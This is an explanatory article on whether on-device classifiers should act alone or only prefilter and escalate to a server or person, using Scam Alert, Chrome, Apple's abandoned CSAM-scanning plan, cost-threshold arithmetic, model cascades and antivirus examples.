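# Limiting on-device classifiers to prefiltering and escalation

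## What on-device classifiers are and why their authority is in dispute

An on-device classifier is a machine-learning model that runs on the user's own equipment, such as a phone, web browser, payment terminal or medical implant. It gives a label or score to each input, such as a photo, message, purchase or heart rhythm. Most of these models handle minor matters, but people disagree about whether one should ever, by itself, cause a police report, a closed account, a refused payment or an electric shock.

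Scam Alert, an optional feature that Meta (2026) began testing in WhatsApp in August, is a typical everyday use of an on-device classifier. When a user turns it on, the phone downloads a model and runs it on incoming messages from people outside the user's contacts. The model, which Meta trained on patterns in conversations that users had reported, estimates from a conversation's wording and structure whether it fits a known scam pattern. If a scam looks likely, the user sees a warning in the chat that the other person cannot see. The user can block the sender, report the chat or carry on talking. A user who thinks the warning is mistaken can mark the chat as trusted, which removes the warning and prevents new ones in that chat. No message content leaves the phone unless the user chooses to send it.

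### From score to action

A classifier gives each message a score, and a warning appears only if the score is above a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, explains this with an email filter. The model gives each email a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the email is spam, and the program treats emails that score above the threshold as spam. If one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. People determine how much authority the model has by choosing the threshold and what happens when a score exceeds it.

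A false positive is an innocent item that the classifier flags, such as a legitimate email sent to the spam folder. A false negative is an item that the classifier should have flagged but missed. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more spam reach the inbox. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores completely separate spam from legitimate email, so the sensible setting depends on which error does more harm.

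Three ratios describe how a classifier performs on a whole population of items. The base rate is the share of all scanned items that really are what the classifier looks for. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the classifier wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that it flags correctly:

false positive rate = false positives / all innocent items

precision = true positives / all flagged items

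A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Even when that rate is one in a thousand, most flags can be wrong if harmful items are rare enough. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this problem. If 0.01 percent of emails are spam, a filter that never flags anything is 99.99 percent accurate.

### Why companies put classifiers on devices

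Google's *Gemini Nano*, the developer guide to a language model that runs on Android phones, gives the usual reasons for running a model locally: sensitive data stays on the device, the model works offline, there is no network delay, and each use costs less.

Privacy matters most in services that use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The company's servers carry scrambled text, so any automatic check of the content has to run on the phone. Health care and finance also have a legal reason to process data on the device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulation in those fields typically limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers.

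*Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) reports that the average malicious website exists for less than ten minutes, so Google's crawlers, which search the web for dangerous pages, may never reach it. A model inside the browser can examine the page when a user opens it. It also receives the same page as the user, whereas some sites show crawlers a harmless version. Some devices, such as a payment terminal on an aircraft or an implant in a patient's chest, may be unable to reach a server. Running a check on a phone also costs the company less than running it on a server, because it uses hardware that the customer has already paid for.

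### Why a classifier judges less well there

Phones have limited memory, battery and computing power, and small sensors have far less. Developers therefore install a small model or a compressed one, such as one that stores its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) with fewer bits. In *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference*, Chattopadhyay, Sutar and colleagues (2025) attribute the "relatively poor inference accuracy" of compact models to their size. What counts as small is changing quickly. In June 2026 Apple presented a phone model with 20 billion weights, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time, alongside a simpler one with 3 billion. Apple still runs its most demanding tasks on servers.

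Customers also have different hardware. In a trial of warnings about scam phone calls, Google ran Gemini Nano on its Pixel 9 phones and smaller models on phones going back to the Pixel 6. Gemini Nano did better, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, and Google then widened the trial for the Pixel 9 and later models only. When phones run different models, the same call could set off a warning on one phone but not on another.

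A model on a phone also has only one user's data to work from. If a scammer sends the same polite greeting to ten thousand strangers in a day, each phone has only one of those messages, while the company's servers have a record of the account sending all of them, even if encryption hides the words. The phone has some advantages, such as access to the user's contact list and the page as the user gets it. But the information it lacks is often what would clear an innocent person or expose a guilty one.

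Mistakes are hard to correct once a model is on millions of devices. *Empowering Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts cloud models, which a company can update in one place, with large on-device deployments, where updates and maintenance are complex. Meta has made updates easier for Scam Alert by making the model a separate download, so a better version does not require a new version of the app. But its privacy safeguards make mistakes harder to correct. Meta receives only anonymous totals of warnings and of users' responses, with random noise added. When a user marks a flagged chat as trusted, Meta gets the last five messages received only if the user agrees to share them. Meta also cannot send a particular model to a particular user, which prevents targeted surveillance but also prevents Meta from fixing the model for one person whose messages it repeatedly misclassifies.

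The phone's owner, or a thief, can study the model, extract its weights and try inputs until one gets through. They can also alter the surrounding software so that the check never runs. Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before machine learning reached phones. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes servers that rely for protection on the client, the program on the user's side. It recommends repeating every such check on the server. MITRE still sees some use in the client's check, because input that the client should have rejected may be a sign of an attack if it reaches the server. Some designers invite inspection. Meta publishes Scam Alert's weights so that outside researchers can confirm that the model looks only for scams, although scammers can presumably read them too.

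### The principle

These weaknesses are the grounds for the design principle that an on-device classifier should never make a consequential decision alone. It may filter cases and pass them on to a server or a person for a decision.

Chrome uses an on-device model to help detect tech support scams, in which a web page pretends that the visitor's computer has a serious fault. According to Bawa and colleagues, the browser runs Gemini Nano on a page's contents when the page has certain features, such as the use of a function that captures the keyboard. The model extracts signals, including the page's apparent intent. If the user has opted in to the browser's Enhanced Protection mode, Chrome sends those signals to Safe Browsing, Google's server-side service, for a "final verdict". Safe Browsing combines them with other information about the site, and if it finds a likely scam, Chrome shows a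 full-page warning. The steps on the device are a prefilter, a first check that only selects which items get a closer look. Sending the signals to Safe Browsing is escalation, which means passing a case from the device to a server or a person with the authority to decide it. The recipient, here Safe Browsing, is the second stage.

Engineers have a reason of their own for escalating, which is to save time and bandwidth without losing accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues put it as a comparison of costs. Let *f* be the probability that the local model's answer is right, given how confident the model is. A wrong answer costs 1, so keeping the local answer costs 1 − *f* on average. Sending the case to the server costs γ, the average price of transmission and delay, and the server is by assumption always right. The device should keep its own answer when

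1 − *f* < γ

and escalate otherwise. With γ at 0.1, it passes on every case in which the chance of error is 10 percent or more.

This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for sorting photos but not for police reports. If a mistake has weight *C* instead of 1, the condition becomes *C*(1 − *f*) < γ. For a mistake a thousand times worse, the device may keep its answer only when the chance of error is below one in ten thousand. The principle takes this reasoning to its limit and requires escalation however confident the model is. An efficient system escalates when the local model is unsure, whereas the principle requires escalation when the score is high, because a high score would otherwise lead to the report or the closed account.

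In this debate, a consequential decision is an outcome that seriously affects a person. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose main duties begin on January 1, 2027, defines the term more narrowly, as a decision about access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. It excludes content moderation, spam filtering, cybersecurity and fraud prevention, areas where many on-device classifiers work. A person who loses an account to a mistaken flag has suffered a consequential decision in the general sense but may have no claim under the Colorado law. But the law also covers automated output that "materially influences" a decision, for instance by scoring or ranking, so a person's final approval does not by itself exempt the software.

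### Four things a flag can do

Much of the disagreement about on-device classifiers becomes clearer once one asks what happens after the flag.

An on-device classifier may do no more than inform the user, as Scam Alert does. Apple's Communication Safety, a similar feature for children, checks photos and videos on the child's device for nudity or gore and offers guidance. Apple receives no indication that the feature found anything. A mistaken warning worries the user and perhaps makes them trust the next one less.

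A flag may also trigger a reversible local action. *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (Stanetsky, Ferracioli and colleagues, 2026) describes Theft Detection Lock, which locks the screen when it infers from motion and context that someone has snatched the phone. An owner who was only running for a bus can unlock it. Google's text-message app can hide suspected spam in a separate folder, and the user can report that a message was not spam. But someone has to notice the mistake in time to reverse it, and a job offer left in the spam folder past its deadline is effectively lost.

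Escalation leaves the outcome open, but it reduces the user's privacy. Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* explains that under Chrome's standard protection, if a site fails a phishing check, the browser may send Google the full web address and parts of the page's content. This matters little for a shopping page, but sending a family photograph or a private conversation may itself be the harm the user feared.

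Last, a flag can cause an irreversible outcome, such as a report to the police or a shock to the heart. Some outcomes that look reversible also belong in this group. A company can restore an account it closed by mistake, but it cannot give back the weeks in which the owner could not reach customers or family photos. The principle targets this group. It gives little reason to object to warnings and screen locks, and it relies on escalation.

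### Where the positions part

Five positions on the principle have serious support.

- On one view the device should report nothing until an account reaches a match threshold, a set number of separate matches; Apple's 2021 plan for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), set out in Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary*, combined such a threshold with review by Apple before any report.
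- A more general view lets the device score every case and pass those above an escalation threshold to a second stage, which alone decides.
- The card industry lets payment terminals approve purchases by themselves within fixed limits, such as the floor limit, the amount at or above which a terminal must seek online approval.
- In emergencies, as with a defibrillator that detects a lethal heart rhythm, the argument is that the device must act at once because waiting for a second opinion is the greater danger.
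- Critics of client-side scanning, which means checking content on the user's device, typically before encryption or upload, hold that the verdict should never leave the device or that the scan should not happen.

They disagree partly about values and partly about facts. One question is how many innocent people a system flags when it scans billions of items and the base rate is low. An escalation threshold makes sense only if the score is calibrated, meaning that the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, and compression may disturb that match. Review protects people only if the reviewer makes a real decision instead of simply confirming the flag. Devices lose their connections, so designers need a fail-safe default, the outcome they choose in advance as least harmful. A check that fails open lets the action proceed, and one that fails closed blocks it. The positions also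 differ in how much they expose to an attacker who has the model's weights, and in how they fit European law on what must happen before a flag becomes a report.

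## The case for reporting nothing until many matches agree

A single match between someone's photo and a list of illegal images could be an accident, but thirty matches in one photo library would be very hard to explain that way. This is why a system might set a match threshold, below which nobody learns anything about the account. Apple's August 2021 plan for iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, is a thoroughly documented example, although Apple never put it into service.

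Apple argued mainly by comparing its plan with the practice of other companies, which scan every photo that customers keep in the cloud. Apple wrote in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) that this practice "creates privacy risk for all users". Under its own plan, Apple would learn about a photo only if it matched a known image of child sexual abuse and the account held a collection of such images. In *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (2021), which Apple published, the cryptographer Benny Pinkas called this "an excellent balance between privacy and utility". Pinkas noted that scanning on a company's servers requires unencrypted images.

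### From a photo to a report

Apple did not have the illegal images. Child safety organizations would supply perceptual hashes of them, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of CSAM. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that similar images get the same or similar codes. Apple's hashing program, NeuralHash, gives a cropped, resized or black-and-white copy the same code as the original. It tests only whether two pictures are the same. Apple stressed that it cannot recognize abuse in a new picture, so a parent's photo of a child in the bath should not match anything.

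Apple (2021), in its *Security Threat Model Review*, promised to use only hashes that at least two organizations in separate sovereign jurisdictions had submitted independently. The rule was meant to stop a government from secretly adding the hash of a political image to the list.

Apple would then scramble each hash with a secret number, a step called blinding, and put the results in a table with random values in the empty places. Every iPhone would carry the same table in its operating system, but neither the phone nor its owner could identify the hashes in it.

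The comparison relied on private set intersection, a technique with which two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, set out the mathematics. Each hash *y* corresponds to a point H(*y*) on an elliptic curve, a structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy and working out the number afterward is infeasible. Apple's secret number is α. Apple publishes a fixed point G and the product L = αG. When the user uploads a photo, the phone looks up an entry P in the table. (The actual protocol looks in two places.) If the photo is on the list, P equals αH(*y*). The phone chooses two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

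Q = βH(*y*) + γG

S = βP + γL

The phone derives an encryption key from S and sends Q, but not S, to Apple. Apple multiplies Q by α. For a listed photo the result is S, so Apple can derive the key. For any other photo the result has no relation to S, and Apple cannot decrypt what the phone sent. The phone performs the same steps in both cases and never learns the outcome.

The phone sends a "safety voucher" with each photo, encrypted in two layers. The inner layer protects the photo's hash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy, with a key that the phone uses for the whole account. The outer layer, which Apple can open only if the photo matches, holds that encrypted package and one share of the account key. After a single match, Apple has only one share of the key and still cannot see the picture.

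### Why two shares reveal nothing when the threshold is three

Threshold secret sharing splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them is enough to recover it, while fewer reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the account key is 5 and the threshold is 3. To keep the numbers small, every result is the remainder after division by 11, so the key must be one of the eleven numbers from 0 to 10. The phone chooses two random numbers, here 4 and 1, and builds the formula

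*f*(*x*) = 5 + 4*x* + *x*²

The key is the value at *x* = 0. Each matching photo gives Apple one of the other values:

- *f*(1) = 10
- *f*(2) = 17, which leaves 6
- *f*(3) = 26, which leaves 4

For every formula of this type, *f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). With three shares, Apple computes 30 − 18 + 4 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5, the key.

With only the first two shares, Apple gets 30 − 18 + *f*(3), or 12 plus an unknown number. Since 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, the key is one more than the missing share. If that share is 4, the key is 5, and if it is 8, the key is 9. The phone chose its two numbers at random, so all eleven values of the missing share are equally likely, and so are all eleven keys. Apple therefore knows no more about the key than it did before the first match. Pinkas accordingly described this part of the system as safe even against unlimited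 computing power. The private set intersection has a weaker guarantee because it depends on the same kinds of encryption that protect most web traffic.

Apple planned a threshold of 30 matches. Below it, every picture would stay hidden, but Apple could still count how many vouchers' outer layers it had opened, and an account with 25 matches would look suspicious. Phones would therefore replace some vouchers with synthetic ones, which open like real matches but contain useless shares. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) gives the example of an account with 95 apparent matches, 25 real and 70 synthetic. Apple could not see the 25 matching pictures or tell how many of the 95 matches were real.

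Synthetic vouchers only partly conceal the number of real matches. In Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, the network security specialist Eric Rescorla pointed out that the number of apparent matches is still an upper limit on the number of real ones. If Apple knew how often phones produced synthetic vouchers, it could also estimate the number of real matches for each account.

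Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could recover its key and open the vouchers of only the matching photos. A server would compare the low-resolution copies with the known images using a second, independent perceptual hash. If this hash also matched, Apple employees would look at the copies. They would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with law enforcement, only if they saw CSAM.

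The reviewers would judge whether a picture showed child sexual abuse, not whether it was on the list. According to Apple, a government that had corrupted the list would therefore also have to tell the reviewers which other pictures to flag and coerce them into doing it. The reviewers could report only accounts that had passed a threshold they did not control.

### How Apple arrived at one in a trillion

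Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion, even before human review. To measure NeuralHash's errors, Apple compared 100 million non-CSAM photographs with the hashes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography produced none.

Apple assumed a worst-case rate of one in a million instead of relying on the measured rate of three in 100 million. It described the margin as "two orders of magnitude", although the ratio is about 33. It also assumed that every customer had a photo library larger than any that existed, and then looked for a threshold that would keep the promise.

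The calculation starts from the number of false matches one would expect in a library, λ, which is the number of photos times the error rate. When λ is small, the chance of at least *T* false matches is roughly

λ^*T* / *T*!

where *T*! means 1 × 2 × … × *T*. A library of 10,000 photos with Apple's assumed error rate has λ = 0.01, which gives the following chances of reaching different thresholds by accident.

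| False matches required | Chance for an innocent library of 10,000 photos |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million |
| 4 | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion |

With a threshold of one, about 1 percent of such libraries would trigger a review of an innocent person's photo. Each further match required makes such an accident hundreds of times less likely. A threshold of five would satisfy Apple's promise for this library. The threshold of 30 is much higher because it assumes a larger library. Working backward from Apple's numbers gives a size of about six million photos.

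The larger test supports Apple's assumed error rate of one in a million better than the pornography test does. Three errors in 100 million are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about nine in 100 million. But zero errors in 500,000 are compatible with a rate as high as six in a million, so the pornography test was too small to confirm the assumption for the pictures most likely to resemble the illegal ones. This hardly matters for ordinary users, because even at six in a million, 10,000 such pictures would produce an average of 0.06 false matches, far below the threshold of 30.

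The calculation requires errors to be independent, which is a bigger uncertainty. In the protocol Bhowmick and colleagues describe, a second copy of a photo with a new identifier contributes a second share, so one falsely matched photo could count more than once.

David Forsyth, a computer vision researcher at the University of Illinois, gave the plan its most favorable outside assessment of accuracy in *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (2021). He judged the false positive rate "low" and the false negative rate, the share of known images that the system would miss, "moderate". He argued that the threshold makes both tolerable, because one false match sets off no alert and someone who stores many known images gives the system many chances to detect them. If the system missed a third of known images, a person with 90 would still average 60 matches. But Forsyth gave no figures and relied on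 material that Apple had shown him. Apple also published the assessment.

Rescorla's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, on Educated Guesswork, calls the derivation "a fairly reasonable procedure for the non-adversarial case" but says that it fails completely when someone deliberately makes harmless pictures whose hashes match illegal ones. The concern was practical, since a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software within two weeks of the announcement. Apple intended the second hash as a defense against such pictures. Rescorla noted that this hash would have to be secret as well as independent, or an attacker could design a picture to match both. Keeping it on servers would help, and Apple could replace it without updating anyone's phone.

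### What the design gives up

Someone with 29 matching images would escape detection, however serious the images were. This follows directly from protecting the innocent, but Apple made the problem worse by applying one threshold to everybody. The owner of a small library has the same threshold as the owner of a hypothetical one with six million photos. Apple said it might change the threshold after more testing, but would never set it below what the one-in-a-trillion promise required. Newly made abuse images would also escape detection, however many there were, because no organization would have hashed them yet.

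With iCloud Photos on, the check would cover photos already in the account as well as new uploads. Anyone could avoid it by turning the service off. Apple offered this limit as a reassurance, but Rescorla pointed out that the technique didn't depend on it. The voucher contains a small copy of the picture, so Apple could review a match without the original and could therefore extend the system to photos that never left the phone.

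The design also hides every match from the user. If a phone revealed its matches, people with illegal images could test which ones were safe to upload. But because of this secrecy, an innocent person cannot correct a mistake early, as a WhatsApp user can by marking a flagged chat as trusted. They would learn of a problem only when Apple disabled their account, and could appeal only then.

The threshold also does not control what is on the list. *Apple letting the content-scanning genie out of the bottle* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) observed that cryptography enforced some of the system's privacy guarantees, but only Apple's policy restricted it to CSAM. If the list contained political posters, the same system would identify people who had collected thirty of them.

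The two-jurisdiction rule makes such an abuse harder, but Rescorla doubted that it was much comfort. Two governments could agree to submit each other's images, perhaps through an intelligence-sharing alliance such as Five Eyes. Apple could also treat countries differently even if every phone had the same list, by filtering the matches on its servers. Apple planned to publish a fingerprint of the list that users could compare with the one on their phones, and to let auditors check how it had built the list. Rescorla replied that users would have to trust the phone to report its own contents truthfully, and that an audit could confirm only which organizations had submitted an image. Human review protects against this problem better than any of the cryptography does, but only if Apple's employees are free to refuse.

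Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk (2026), in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, found a gap in the threshold. Apple uses convergent encryption, which turns identical files into identical encrypted files, so it can keep one copy for several customers. Suppose one person sends an illegal picture to another and both upload it. If the recipient passes the threshold, Apple can see the picture and identify everyone who has stored the same file, including the sender, who may have only that one match. Canetti and colleagues describe the photos as end-to-end encrypted, but according to Rescorla they were not, so Apple could have read the sender's copy anyway. The gap would have mattered most if Apple had later introduced end-to-end encryption, which Rescorla suggested as a possible motive for a plan that was otherwise "a little puzzling".

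### Why Apple dropped the plan

Criticism led Apple to change the plan before it collapsed. Apple had first named only NCMEC as a definite source of hashes and had not said how many matches it would require. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reported that about ten days later, Apple announced the threshold of 30 and the rule about multiple countries. These changes did not satisfy people who objected to any scanning of private devices.

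Apple paused the plan, then abandoned it in December 2022. Cult of Mac reported that Apple said only, "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data." Apple explained its decision more fully in August 2023, after Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, asked it to honor its original intention. In a letter from Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, Apple (2023) said it had concluded that it could not implement the plan without "ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

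Neuenschwander wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves. He also wrote that searching for one kind of content could create demand for other searches, including of encrypted messages, and that building the system for one government could oblige Apple to adapt it for more. He asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. Two years earlier, Apple had answered much the same question by pointing to its audits, its two-jurisdiction rule and its promise to refuse government demands, but in 2023 it no longer treated those safeguards as sufficient.

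The letter also mentioned innocent parents on other platforms who had got into trouble over ordinary pictures of their babies. Those cases are an argument against software that judges unfamiliar photos, but they have little force against a system that looks for copies of known ones. Neuenschwander did not say that the threshold would have failed or that the one-in-a-trillion figure was wrong. Apple withdrew because it doubted that it could limit the system to its purpose, so the withdrawal does little to weaken the statistical case for a threshold.

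Some experts still wanted the plan back. In July 2022, while it was on hold, Hany Farid, who invented the widely used image-matching system PhotoDNA, urged Apple to revive it (Hern, 2022, *Apple should scan iPhones for child abuse images, says scanning technology inventor*). Apple instead expanded Communication Safety, its on-device warnings for children. By the time of the 2023 letter, Apple had turned the feature on by default for all child accounts, extended it to video and offered a similar warning to adults.

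## The case for letting the device score and someone else decide

A match threshold can work when offenders keep many copies of known files. It helps little against a new scam page or an infected attachment, because a single one can do all the damage. Risk-scored escalation treats each case separately. The device drops cases with low scores and passes on the rest, including cases that look certain. Only a server or a person can then act against anyone.

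### Comparing the costs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' rule for calling the server puts one price on every mistake, but missing a criminal and accusing an innocent person are different harms. Let *q* be the probability that a case is a real violation, *c* the cost of a review, *M* the harm of a miss and *F* the harm of a false action. Assume for now that the device's score is a true probability and that the reviewer is always right. The average costs are then:

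- ignoring the case: *qM*
- sending it to review: *c*
- acting without review: (1 − *q*)*F*

Ignoring a case has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when *qM* < *c*, that is, when *q* is below *c*/*M*. Acting without review has a lower expected loss than reviewing when (1 − *q*)*F* < *c*, that is, when *q* is above 1 − *c*/*F*. Cases between these two thresholds should go to review.

Suppose a review costs $5, a miss $1,000 and a false action $10,000. The lower limit, the escalation threshold, is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The upper limit is 1 − 5/10,000, or 0.9995.

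| Probability of a real violation | Ignore | Review | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | **$1** | $5 | $9,990 |
| 0.3 | $300 | **$5** | $7,000 |
| 0.999 | $999 | **$5** | $10 |
| 0.9999 | $999.90 | $5 | **$1** |

Review has the lowest expected loss over more than 99 percent of the score range. That range may not include 99 percent of cases, since most ordinary photos and messages should score near zero.

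The upper limit rises with *F*, the harm of a false action. If that harm is valued at $1 million, the device may act alone only on scores above 0.999995, and the limit approaches 1 as *F* grows without bound. "Never alone" is therefore the extreme case of the cost rule, and it suits someone who thinks no saving on reviews could justify a false police report. Anyone who puts a finite price on such a report has to accept, at least in principle, that some score is high enough to act on.

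Even if acting against an innocent person has a finite cost, here $10,000, a ban on the device acting alone wastes at most the cost of one review per case, here $5. If the model is overconfident and one in a hundred of its near-certain cases is innocent, letting it act alone costs an average of $100 per case. A developer who wanted to rely on the 0.9995 limit would have to show that fewer than one in 2,000 of the cases above it are innocent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 6,000 checked cases without a mistake.

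The argument depends on review being cheap. If a review cost more than about $909, it would never be worth buying, and the best policy would be for the device to act alone whenever *q* was above 0.909.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

Engineers have long known a simpler version of this rule as the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best rule for rejecting cases and a general relation between the rejection rate and the error rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If every error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the classifier should answer yes above 1 − *c*, no below *c*, and reject everything in between. These are the limits derived above with *M* and *F* both set to 1.

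*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. The objection about probabilities is weaker than it looks because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, the classifier only needs to put a case on the correct side of each threshold. If a rejection costs 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both are above 0.8.

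A limit of 0.9995 leaves far less room for error, and it depends on how heavily false accusations are weighted, which few people could agree on. Barring the device from acting alone removes both problems, because designers then have to set only the lower limit, *c*/*M*, which does not depend on *F*.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a similar rule for doctors. A doctor withholds treatment when disease is unlikely and orders a test when the probability is in the middle range. The rule differs from escalation when disease is likely enough, because the doctor then treats without testing. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that this method leads to too little testing because it treats every test as a yes-or-no answer with fixed error rates, although many tests give graded results that a doctor can read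 more or less strictly depending on the patient. The same criticism would apply to an escalation rule whose second stage is a server model that returns a score, so the range of scores sent for review should probably be wider than a calculation based on yes-or-no answers suggests.

A cascade is a series of increasingly large models, each of which receives only what the previous one passes on. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) cites the Viola-Jones face detector as a classic example. Its simple early stages discard parts of an image that contain no face, and more complex stages examine the rest. An early stage can rule out a face but cannot confirm one, and the principle limits devices in the same way. Many newer cascades treat any confident answer from the small model as final, whether yes or no.

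*Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) drops the assumption that the second stage is always right. If the large model errs at a rate *r* and calling it costs γ, the small model should keep its answer when its chance of being right is at least

1 − *r* − γ

If the server is wrong 8 percent of the time and a call costs 0.02, the threshold is 0.9. The formula doesn't depend on the small model, so a company could use the same threshold on old and new phones if each phone's model is calibrated. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) warns that a plain confidence threshold doesn't formally guarantee reliability, and proposes a statistical method for choosing which local answers to keep.

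Cascades can recover most of a large model's accuracy in less time. *Intern-Decision* (2026) reports a test on 111 difficult items. A small model alone got 82 right, and a larger model got 99. When the small model kept its high-confidence answers and passed the other 42 items (38 percent) to the larger one, the pair got 97 right. The estimated running time was 140 seconds, against 300 for the large model alone. However, the test was small, and the small model alone took only about five seconds.

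*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) measured cascades that score educational assessments with pairs of Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The cascades cost 49 to 81 percent less than always using the large model, and their median delay was 61 to 82 percent shorter. For Claude and GPT, the loss of scoring quality was too small to distinguish from zero, although the Claude data did not rule out a modest loss.

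Both sets of savings are relative to sending everything to the large model. A company that now lets the device decide everything would pay more and wait longer if it added escalation. The principle would also require the device to escalate every confident "violation" verdict, which the cascades in these tests did not do. That should add little to the bill if violations are rare.

In learning to defer, the referral rule accounts for who will receive the case, because an expert may do well where the model does poorly, or may do just as poorly. Developers train the rule on past cases that include the expert's answers, so that it refers a case when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends the method to several experts and suggests medical triage as a use, but warns of over-reliance on imperfect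 experts and of unclear accountability when a model and a person share a decision. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers experts whose quality changes over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts who are overloaded.

This research supports escalation, but not an absolute ban on the device acting alone. A system that has learned to defer lets the device act wherever it does better than the person. The case for a ban also has to assume that a mistaken action is extraordinarily harmful, or that even the device's highest scores can't be trusted.

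### How browsers, antivirus programs and voice assistants escalate

Chrome's scam detector, as Google launched it in 2025, followed the design closely. The model on the device extracted signals, and Safe Browsing gave the verdict. According to Bawa and colleagues, Google also adds newly discovered scam sites to the blocklists that protect users of the standard mode, so one person's escalated case can protect people whose browsers send no such signals.

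*Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google moved the Gemini analysis itself to its servers in October 2026. Because the browser sends the text of the page the user received, this approach can still catch short-lived scam pages and analyze the same version the user sees. It gives up some privacy, since Chrome previously sent only the model's summary signals.

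Google also divided its warnings into two levels for users of Enhanced Protection. Sites that Google is confident are dangerous still get a full-page red warning, while sites that only resemble known scams get a milder one. Google said that this allows it to show more warnings, and the cost rule explains why. Suppose that a further check would cost $5. If a mistaken red warning does $100 of harm, Google should show it without that check only when the probability that the site is dangerous is above 0.95. If a mistaken mild warning does $20 of harm, a probability above 0.75 is enough. Rijo noted that Google had not published its actual thresholds or explained how it would review a mistaken verdict.

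Google's evidence that Enhanced Protection helps users is thin. Google says the mode makes users ten times safer (Li, 2026, *Google says Chrome’s Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer*). *Google Chrome verbessert Schutz vor Phishing und Online-Betrug* (Hesse, 2026) points out that this figure compares the average number of warnings users see, not the number of attacks Chrome prevents. Mistaken warnings would also raise the figure.

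Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, escalates suspicious files. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes one case. At 12:46 a.m. on February 3, 2018, a computer in North Carolina encountered a new variant of Emotet, a family of malware that targets bank customers. Defender ran the file in a simulation, and a small local model rated the file's sequence of instructions as probably malicious. Defender then sent Microsoft's servers a description of the file, including its name, size, simulated behavior and partial hashes.

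The servers ran about 30 larger models, at least nine of which classified the file as malware. They combined these results with reputation data and lists of permitted software, then instructed the computer to block the file. Such an exchange takes a fraction of a second, and no person had to approve the decision. The attackers targeted more than a thousand potential victims in the next half hour, and Microsoft says that Defender protected all of them. The servers had the advantage of larger models and information from other computers. Microsoft adds that attackers cannot test its servers without being noticed, as they can with a copy of the local program.

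If the servers cannot decide from a description, Defender locks the file and uploads a copy for closer analysis. Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight* says this process can often cut the response time for new malware from hours to seconds. The process covers programs and scripts that come from the internet.

However, Defender does not follow the principle strictly. Microsoft describes local models that reach a verdict within milliseconds and other local engines that block malicious behavior, and says the cloud helps mainly against new threats. The computer therefore acts alone on familiar cases and escalates the rest, as an accuracy cascade would.

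Voice assistants use several stages because an always-on microphone picks up a lot of speech meant for someone else. In Apple's *Hey Siri*, a tiny neural network on a low-power chip listens for the phrase. If its score is high enough, it wakes the main processor, which checks the sound with a larger network. In the first iPhones with this arrangement, both networks had five layers, with 32 units per layer in the small network and 192 in the larger one. Another check compares the voice with the owner's. The recording then goes to Apple's server, which cancels the request if its speech recognizer detects a different phrase, such as "Hey Seriously".

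Apple also makes the phone more sensitive for a few seconds after a score just below the threshold, so that it responds if the user repeats the phrase. The device can thus collect more evidence about a doubtful case before anyone has to decide it.

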